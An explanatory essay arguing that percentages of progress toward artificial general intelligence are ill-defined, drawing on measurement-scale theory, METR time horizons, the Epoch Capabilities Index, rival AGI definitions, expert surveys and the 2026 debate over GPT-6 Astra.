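# What would count as finishing artificial general intelligence, and why "percent of the way there" is ill-defined

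## What a percentage of progress claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though the exact threshold is disputed. Whole-brain emulation, a separate goal, is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of practically all of one brain. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People often describe progress toward these goals as a percentage. For example, a commentator might say that AI is 60% of the way to human-level intelligence, or assume that a working simulation of a rat's brain would take researchers a known fraction of the way to simulating a human brain.

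A percentage of this kind presupposes a starting point, an end point and a quantity that someone can measure between them. If *start*, *now* and *end* stand for the values of that quantity at the beginning, today and at completion, then

$$\text{progress fraction} = \frac{\text{now} - \text{start}}{\text{end} - \text{start}}$$

All three values are easy to find on a road. A driver who joins a motorway at kilometre 40, has reached kilometre 190 and wants to leave at kilometre 640 has covered 150 of 600 kilometres, or 25%. The destination doesn't move, and every kilometre is the same length. The 25% is a statement about distance that is either true or false, and the driver can check it with an odometer. It doesn't determine when the driver will arrive, since the last stretch may be slow.

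A percentage of progress requires a start, a quantity to measure and an end, and none of these is settled for AGI. The start could be the first electronic computers, the first large language models, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The quantity could be exam scores, the length of the tasks a system completes, the share of paid work it can do, or the research effort already spent. The end depends on which definition of AGI one accepts.

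### Which scales give a stable fraction

Only some kinds of numbers support this arithmetic. Stevens (1946), in *On the theory of scales of measurement*, distinguished four levels of measurement. According to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, he meant them for social scientists who had to measure things they could not count. Nominal numbers are only labels, like the numbers on players' shirts. An ordinal scale gives an order but not the size of the differences. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with lengths, counts and temperatures in kelvins. The summary table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw test scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals, and standard scores (the kind behind IQ) as interval with a question mark.

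The progress fraction works on an interval scale. Suppose someone re-expresses a quantity $x$ as $ax + b$, with $a$ positive, which is what a change of unit and zero amounts to. The $b$ drops out of each difference and the $a$ drops out of the division:

$$\frac{(a\,\text{now}+b)-(a\,\text{start}+b)}{(a\,\text{end}+b)-(a\,\text{start}+b)} = \frac{\text{now}-\text{start}}{\text{end}-\text{start}}$$

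Water heated from 20 °C to 60 °C is halfway to boiling at 100 °C. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 68, 140 and 212, and the fraction is still one half (72/144). A true zero matters only when someone ignores the starting temperature and divides the current temperature by the final one. That calculation gives 60% in Celsius, 66% in Fahrenheit and 89% in kelvins.

On an ordinal scale, however, the percentage depends on how the levels are numbered. Mineralogists give talc a hardness of 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so corundum appears to be 89% of the way from talc to diamond. But the numbers record only which mineral scratches which. If diamond were relabelled 40, every scratch test would have the same result, but corundum would be only 21% of the way. As long as *now* lies strictly between *start* and *end*, some relabelling that keeps the order will produce any percentage between 0 and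 100. A percentage on an ordinal scale therefore shows only that progress has started and not finished.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's typology for decades. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use his terms today, notably the designers of statistical software, neither answer the old criticisms nor take account of newer methods of data analysis. That dispute is about whether the four types should govern an analyst's choice of method, and the algebra above holds whichever side is right. If two labellings fit the evidence equally well but give different percentages, anyone who quotes one of them should give a reason for choosing it.

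Taking logarithms keeps values in the same order but changes the intervals between them. On a linear scale, the step from 1 hour to 2 hours equals the step from 8 to 9, but on a logarithmic scale it equals the step from 8 to 16, because both are doublings. So a percentage of progress generally changes, sometimes by a great deal, when the scale changes from linear to logarithmic. A logarithmic scale also has no natural starting point. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which puts a system that can do nothing infinitely far below every system that can do something, so anyone who counts in doublings has to choose a later starting point.

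### A worked example with time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure that suits the formula better than most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Despite its name, it does not measure how long a system can run unattended.

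METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length $t$. It runs the AI system on each task six times. Then it fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

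$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted separately for each AI system. At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The suite has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 29% of them, METR relies on an expert's value because the human timings were missing or unusable.

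Take GPT-4 as the start. METR (2026) put its horizon at 3.5 minutes in the January edition of the data. For *now*, take Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Nothing in the data picks out an end point, so any choice is a stipulation. With one working month of 167 hours, everything in minutes, the linear fraction is

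$$\frac{960 - 3.5}{10{,}020 - 3.5} \approx 10\%$$

and the logarithmic one, which counts doublings, is

$$\frac{\log_2(960/3.5)}{\log_2(10{,}020/3.5)} = \frac{8.10}{11.48} \approx 71\%$$

The start, the model, the tasks and the end point are identical in the two calculations.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The right-hand half of the table uses this newer one-week figure, which is second-hand and rounded, and takes a work week as 40 hours.

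| End point | Linear, 16 hours | Logarithmic, 16 hours | Linear, 40 hours | Logarithmic, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10% | 71% | 24% | 82% |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 0.8% | 54% | 2% | 63% |
| Unlimited horizon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is for someone who thinks that a general intelligence should be able to carry on a project of any length. Any finite horizon is zero percent of the way to that end point, however one counts.

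The values come from different editions of METR's data, so comparing them calls for caution. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, between the GPT-4 figure and the Mythos figure, and the November suite contains far longer tasks than the earlier one. The mismatch hardly matters at the lower end, where Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a time of 4 minutes instead of 3.5, which only moves the 71% to 70%. It matters more at the upper end, because METR's older suite runs out of hard tasks at sixteen hours, and METR marks longer measurements with that suite as unreliable. So the 10% and the 71% are both lower bounds.

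Time has a true zero and equal units, so a linear percentage is correct, rather than a logarithmic one, if the time horizon is all one cares about. But people quote horizons as a stand-in for capability, and then the right percentage depends on how capability grows with hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was double that for the previous leader, released just two months before. If capability is linear in hours, those two months contributed as much as the whole earlier history of AI. If every doubling adds the same amount of capability, they contributed as much as an advance from 30 seconds to one minute. The second reading is easier to believe, but that isn't evidence that doublings are equal steps in capability.

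Nguyen and Fithian tested the logarithmic reading on METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that it fails over part of the range. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, they let it follow any smooth increasing curve that fitted the successes and failures. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, the starting point in the example, is in the flat part, and 3.1 of the 8.1 doublings between 3.5 minutes and 16 hours fall below 30 minutes. Excluding those doublings would lower the 71% to about 60%, assuming the straight part of the curve continues to month-long tasks, which the suite's tasks are too short to test.

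The difficulty scale they estimate is an interval scale, meaning that only its unit and zero are arbitrary. A progress fraction between two points inside the suite would therefore stay the same if the unit or zero changed. But it would only measure progress from one software task to another, and it would depend on the relationship they assume between difficulty and success.

The starting point is easier to manipulate than the end. Lee gives GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a horizon of about 30 seconds. Measuring from there raises the logarithmic fraction for one working month from 71% to 76%. Measuring from an imaginary system with a horizon of one second raises it to 82%, and a horizon of one millisecond raises it to 88%. As the starting horizon approaches zero, the fraction approaches 100%, with no change in any real machine. The linear fraction stays at about 10% throughout.

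The percentage also depends on the choice of tasks and success rate. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's suite at about 4 hours at 80% success. That is 2.4% of a working month, counted linearly from zero. For real work inside AI companies, at the same success rate, Naam gets about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Both are under 0.2% of the month.

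Some of that gap comes from differences in how people time the humans. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. A specialist who knows it may be several times faster, which shortens the "length" of the same job. Naam cites an estimate of up to a factor of ten for this effect. The whole gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark and those on real work is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, so even a tenfold timing effect would leave a factor of three or four. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to spread over several orders of magnitude, and its November update supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.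 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can argue about which of these tasks belong in a measure of general intelligence, and until they settle that, the value of *now* depends on which reasonable task suite they choose.

### A scale with no zero and no end

Averaging over many tests looks like a way out of the dependence on one suite. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, does something more careful than averaging in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using the models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder, so that a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. The underlying equation is a close relative of METR's:

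$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shape running from 0 to 1. Epoch fits all the values together and reports each model's $C_m$.

Epoch AI explains that an ECI score means nothing in isolation because the scale is arbitrary. The same GPT-5 model scored 2.7 on an early version and 150 on a later one because Epoch had changed the scaling convention. Differences between scores are supposed to be meaningful, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. In Stevens's terms, Epoch is claiming an interval scale. How far that claim holds depends on the logistic curve, which is a conventional choice. Another S-shaped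 curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently.

Dividing an ECI score by anything is therefore a mistake, just as it is with degrees Celsius. The index also has no maximum. The logistic curve approaches 1 without reaching it, so a model with a perfect score on every benchmark would have no finite ECI score, and Epoch can always add a harder benchmark. Any end point, such as 200, would have to come from outside the index. Ranking first on the index can't serve as the end point either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

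The index does allow a kind of comparison that people often confuse with a progress fraction. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio divides one difference by another, so the unit and the zero cancel, and the calculation needs no end point. "Twice as fast as last year" can therefore be meaningful for a quantity even when "70% of the way there" is not.

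When Epoch launched the ECI, it also noted that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady gains on the index and exponential growth in time horizons are therefore largely the same trend on two scales. Measuring progress in points favours the logarithmic percentage, while measuring it in hours favours the linear one. The correlation between the two measures cannot establish on which scale equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

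### The genome project and the case for counting in doublings

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has long defended logarithmic counting with the example of the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and aimed to sequence human DNA within 15 years. Halfway through, he recalls in *An interview with Ray Kurzweil, the "father" of the singularity* (2009), sceptics pointed out that the project had finished only 1% of the job. He answered that "by the time you get to 1 per cent you're only seven doublings away". Seven doublings do turn 1% into 128%. *Expect exponential progress*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor that makes the same case, adds that the amount of data was doubling every year and that the project finished two years early.

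Kurzweil's example of the Human Genome Project is stronger when progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. He has said in his talks that researchers had about 0.01% of the sequence when the project began. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a factor of 100, as is going from 1% to 100%. On that scale, the project was halfway done when it reached 1%, about halfway through its allotted time.

This is no accident. If a quantity grows as $x(t) = x_0\,2^{t/d}$, doubling every $d$ years, then

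$$\frac{\log x(t_{\text{now}}) - \log x_0}{\log x(t_{\text{end}}) - \log x_0} = \frac{t_{\text{now}}}{t_{\text{end}}}$$

with time counted from the start. Under steady exponential growth, the logarithmic fraction is the share of the *waiting time* that has passed. The sceptics were right that 99% of the letters were missing, and wrong to infer from this that 99% of the time lay ahead.

The logarithmic percentage is therefore a forecast, and it is only as good as the assumption that the doubling continues at the same rate. For time horizons, the rate has varied. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, compared with every 3.6 months in the recent report. The 3.4 doublings between 16 hours and a working month would take about one year at the faster rate and two at the slower. The growth of the genome data also depended partly on luck. In a comment on a version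 of the story in which the project reaches 1% after nine years, the blogger akkartik (2007) calls the arrival of shotgun sequencing, a faster method of reading DNA, a lucky break.

The same account contains a different objection to the sceptics: 1% of the map was not 1% of the task, because the task included inventing the technology to do the rest. Progress measured by effort could therefore give a different percentage from progress measured by letters read. Both measures at least have an end, because a genome has a definite number of letters and everyone could agree on what it would mean to have read them. If the goal is to understand the genome rather than read it, the end is further away. Kurzweil makes this point himself, describing the completion of the sequence around 2003 as just the beginning of a more daunting process.

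### The argument that the fraction is ill-defined

The objection to percentages for AGI is an argument with four premises:

1. A progress fraction needs an agreed end point.
2. It needs a quantity on at least an interval scale.
3. Someone must know the remaining work well enough to measure it.
4. For AGI, these conditions fail.

Therefore the progress fraction for AGI is ill-defined.

Calling a percentage "ill-defined" is a stronger criticism than calling it "unknown" or "imprecise". If a driver's odometer breaks, the share of the road already covered is unknown, but it still has a definite value, which a passenger with a map could find. A measurement with wide error bars is imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even with the start at GPT-4 and the end at one working month, the linear fraction could be anything from 3% to 40% and the logarithmic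 one anything from 56% to 88%. More tasks and more test runs would narrow those ranges. But even with perfect data, the percentage would depend on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic and whether the end is a month or a year, because the phrase "percent of the way to AGI" does not specify which calculation to do.

A percentage of progress is well-defined once someone has chosen the measure, the endpoints and the scale. For example, "71% of the doublings from a 3.5-minute to a 167-hour horizon, at 50% success on METR's software tasks" is clumsy but well-defined. A looser phrase can also be acceptable. If all the sensible ways of filling in the details gave answers between 60% and 70%, we could say "about two thirds" without choosing among them. In the worked example, however, fairly ordinary choices give answers ranging from zero to more than 80%.

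Each premise can be challenged. Premise 1 may be too strong in requiring an agreed end point. A speaker who states an end point has supplied what their own claim needs, even if others don't accept it, and the dispute is then about whether that end point should be called AGI. Against premise 2, a defender of percentage claims can say that a good enough interval scale only needs further work of the sort Nguyen and Fithian have begun. Some scores run from 0 to 100% by construction, like the AGI Score that Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025. Such a score attempts to supply both a quantity and an end point, and if it succeeds, premise 4 is false.

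Premise 3, that nobody can measure the remaining work, supports the conclusion least directly, because on its own it shows only that the percentage is unknown. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture has a clear end point, a valid proof, but doesn't know how much work is left. That fraction is naturally called unknown, because once the proof exists a historian could look back and say how far along the work had been. To show that the percentage is ill-defined, premise 3 needs a further claim, that there is no fixed amount of remaining work, for instance because the amount depends on which of several routes researchers take. Without that claim, the case that the percentage is ill-defined rests on the end point and the scale.

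## Rival end points for artificial general intelligence

The first premise is that a progress fraction needs an agreed end point. AGI has no universally accepted definition (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), but that alone doesn't show that the end point is missing. If the rival definitions all described nearly the same thing, a percentage measured against one would be about right for the others. The end point is missing only if a system could satisfy one definition and fall well short of another.

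### Five definitions

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people's test results correlate, and they adapt the psychologists' tests for machines. The standard is what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not their combined expertise, so a machine could qualify without knowing how to remove an appendix or audit a bank. They leave out motor skills and touch, and they say their measurement doesn't directly predict automation.

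OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and each gives a different end point. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable also depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a government began to pay people who look after elderly relatives at home, the stock of economically valuable work would grow, and a system that had only just met the definition could stop meeting it without any change to the system.

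Automation could also move the threshold. When machines do some kind of work cheaply, its price tends to fall, so its share of all valuable work may shrink as they take it over. Forecasters often avoid this problem by using a fixed list of jobs. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites a common threshold of this type, which is AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

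Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* gives several end points. It classifies systems as narrow or general and grades their performance at five levels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. It ties these levels to percentiles of human performance, with Competent starting at the median skilled adult, and grades autonomy separately. According to Aguilera Briones, DeepMind's researchers placed the leading language models of the time at Emerging and thought Competent came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The levels form an ordinal scale, so a general system at the second level is not 40% of the way to the top.

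François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, proposed in 2019 that intelligence be defined as how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. High scores on familiar tasks may only show how much practice a system has had. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, bases its end point on this idea. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

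Surveys of AI researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their end point. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns feasibility rather than adoption. Requiring machines to be better at every task sets a very high bar, and requiring them to be cheaper raises it further. A machine that outperformed every specialist but cost twice a specialist's salary to run would fall short of HLMI, though it might satisfy the other four definitions.

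For each definition, the table gives an imaginary system that meets it and fails another.

| Imaginary system | Meets | Fails | Reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good graduate's memory, reasoning and general knowledge, but no profession | Well-educated adult | OpenAI Charter | Does not outperform accountants, nurses or programmers at their own work |
| Outperforms people at most paid work by consulting files, but cannot itself store a new memory | OpenAI Charter | Well-educated adult | Lacks one of the required mental abilities |
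| Matches the median skilled adult across mental tasks, but acts only when prompted | DeepMind's Competent level | OpenAI Charter | Is neither highly autonomous nor better than people |
| Learns anything as fast as a person does, but has so far learned almost nothing | Efficient learning | Well-educated adult | Knows no history, science or mathematics |
| A fleet of millions of machines, each built for one task | HLMI | DeepMind's Competent level | Every machine in the fleet is narrow |

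The second system is the least far-fetched of these. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, it scored zero on storing long-term memories, although people were already using it for paid work. Aguilera Briones writes that the definitions from DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet measure three different quantities. If that is right, better measurement won't make them agree.

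### The same experts, two wordings, 69 years

Experts also give very different dates when the end point is worded differently. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues during the previous year. For each milestone, half the respondents estimated the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

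For the HLMI question, which 1,714 people answered, that year is 2047. A separate question, which 774 people answered, asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It had the same instructions about jury service and feasibility, and the year for full automation is 2116.

The average answer puts full automation 69 years after HLMI. This gap is strange, especially in its direction, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Other editions of the survey show the same pattern. The 2022 edition gave 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, and the 2016 edition had a gap of more than sixty years.

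Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. If both descriptions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but they also list differences that could matter:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Only the question on labour came after a series of concrete cases. Respondents first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go.
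- Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered the question on labour with the year in which employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

The first of these, the missing sentence, seems unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents would have to expect disruptions that hold science back for decades. The concrete cases are a more plausible cause, because it's easier to believe that machines will do "every task" than that they will do everything a particular surgeon does. The two end points may also really differ, since a job requires someone to decide which tasks need doing and to fit the results together, and respondents might not count that as one of the tasks. The format of the question has a smaller effect. People who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away and people who gave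 years put it 17 years away, a difference about a quarter as large as the gap between the two wordings.

These dates imply different percentages. Suppose that work toward AGI began in 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Then, according to this one survey of one profession, 75% of the wait for HLMI had passed by 2023, and 44% of the wait for full automation.

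A newer survey, published in September 2026, puts the median year for HLMI at 2042. That five-year shift is small compared with the effect of replacing "tasks" with "occupations".

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of expert forecasters, counts an AI system as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gives 2047. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate of the chance of that happening was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, and would give it even odds only by a date some years later.

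This 2050 date and the 2047 date for HLMI are for different end points, so their closeness doesn't show that the experts roughly agree. HLMI includes physical work and a condition on price, while the institute's definition includes neither.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, people had looked at the same results and reached opposite conclusions, with some announcing that AGI had arrived and others that it had not.

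Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) relays the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI, according to Business Standard.

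Brockman had been more definite earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he said he was "70 to 80% there" and described AGI as a floor, meaning that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its performance would stay uneven. That is a claim about a system's weakest abilities, so its greatest successes can't confirm it. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows. That score is hard to reconcile with an ability to do almost any such task, unless people fail most of those workflows too.

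Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out that he offered no definition or further evidence. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. His criterion then, which R&D World calls modest, was that an AI agent would create an app that became worth a billion dollars, went viral for a while and then faded. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't be the system that brought it about in September, so either Huang had changed end points or he had none in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly does, which is a good reason to ask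 him for a definition but isn't evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

The most explicit claim that AGI has arrived came from Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the consultancy Forrester. Their *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that Forrester published in August 2025. They define AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and they say it arrives in four stages. The first stage requires only effective work within one domain, under close supervision. They judged that Astra barely met the criteria for tool-building, because it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games, and for learning, although what it learns disappears when the session ends. They called collaboration "the thin leg". Their verdict follows from their criteria, but a system that works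 in one domain under close supervision lacks most of what the other definitions mean by "general", and their own definition includes the words "across domains".

The evidence that impressed people most came from ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test set-up, and in the more favourable set-up it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the puzzles, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Success on one kind of puzzle could not show that a system meets a definition of AGI that demands *any* skill a human can acquire.

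Other sceptics used other end points. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, took AGI to require all human cognitive capabilities, and told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. The AGI Society held that the published evidence does not yet support the claim. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society's review distinguishes abilities that nobody has comparably tested from abilities that Astra has been shown to lack. Johnson didn't accept the claim either, but she objected that no definition is stable enough to test Astra against. If she is right, rejecting the claim is no better supported than accepting it.

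The two sides did dispute some of the facts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate, which is how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. But correcting facts like this would not have made Huang and Walsh agree. Forrester's yes and ARC Prize's no could both be correct, each by its own definition.

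### Have the goalposts moved?

People who believe that AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. They complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, somebody declares that the test never measured intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe AGI as a constantly moving goalpost. Forrester accuses Marcus in particular, saying that he helped to write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

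The dates don't support this version of the charge. The harder standard came first, in a bet Marcus recalls making with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The definition he co-signed came out in 2025. Part of the complaint still stands, because Marcus has put his name to two end points of very different difficulty and can use whichever one a new system hasn't reached.

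The ARC tests are a better case for the accusers. In 2019 Chollet argued that the first test could measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence, and the announcement of a prize in 2024 described a solution as on the critical path to AGI. AI systems have since nearly solved that test, and two harder ones have followed. But "on the critical path" means only that AGI requires a solution, so a system could solve the test and still fall well short of AGI. ARC Prize stated when it launched the third test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its later verdict on Astra was consistent with that. It also admits that it wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to solve unfamiliar puzzles, when Astra needed fewer.

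The sceptics' best reply is that a test can be a sensible proxy until something passes it. Among people, skill at chess or mathematics comes with many other abilities, so a good score is evidence of those abilities too. A machine may reach the same score without them. Marcus explains in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that mathematics may be an especially poor guide because software can check a proof and developers can generate endless training problems with guaranteed answers. Neither is possible for, say, a military strategy.

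This reply is sound, but a critic who can dismiss every passed test as a poor proxy need never admit that AGI has arrived. To use it fairly, a critic should say which ability the test was supposed to indicate and then show that the system lacks it. It also matters whether the critic names the missing ability in advance. Walsh would very likely find his eight-year-old's tasks if he searched long enough, but a search through everything people can do is almost bound to turn up something. A search for things Astra does better than people would succeed too. The bet with Brundage avoids this problem because its ten tasks have been fixed since 2024. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had managed any of them.

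Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the people announcing AGI are the ones who have moved the goalposts, by making them easier to reach. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Recent accounts replace that competence with benchmark scores or a share of paid work.

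They have a point about the benchmarks, but the older definition is not much help as a finishing line. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, which comes in degrees, and they don't specify how much of it is enough. There was also no single original standard to weaken. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

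### Contested, or only unstated?

Aguilera Briones argues that we can't expect further evidence about machines to settle the dispute. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. People argue endlessly over how to apply such words without being confused about them, because applying one to something also praises it. "Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. It expresses approval, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival parties know they are in a dispute.

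Gallie also required the parties to recognise a common exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do in this case. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. But people pick out different features of it, such as what an educated person knows, what a worker can earn, or how quickly a child learns a new game.

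Aguilera Briones illustrates the disagreement with a claim common between 2023 and 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. If AGI is defined by task performance, the claim can succeed when the tasks are broad enough. If it is defined by replacing workers, judging the claim requires evidence about employment. Those systems rank as Emerging on DeepMind's levels. They don't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the adult's whole range of abilities, or Chollet's, because they learn too inefficiently. The claim sounds strong because it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition but applies an easy one.

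A defender of the claim can answer that the demanding definitions set the wrong standard. If a system already does most of what an educated adult does for a living, it's unclear why the design of its memory should matter. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that the dispute is then about which definition should have authority, and more tests of the system can't settle that.

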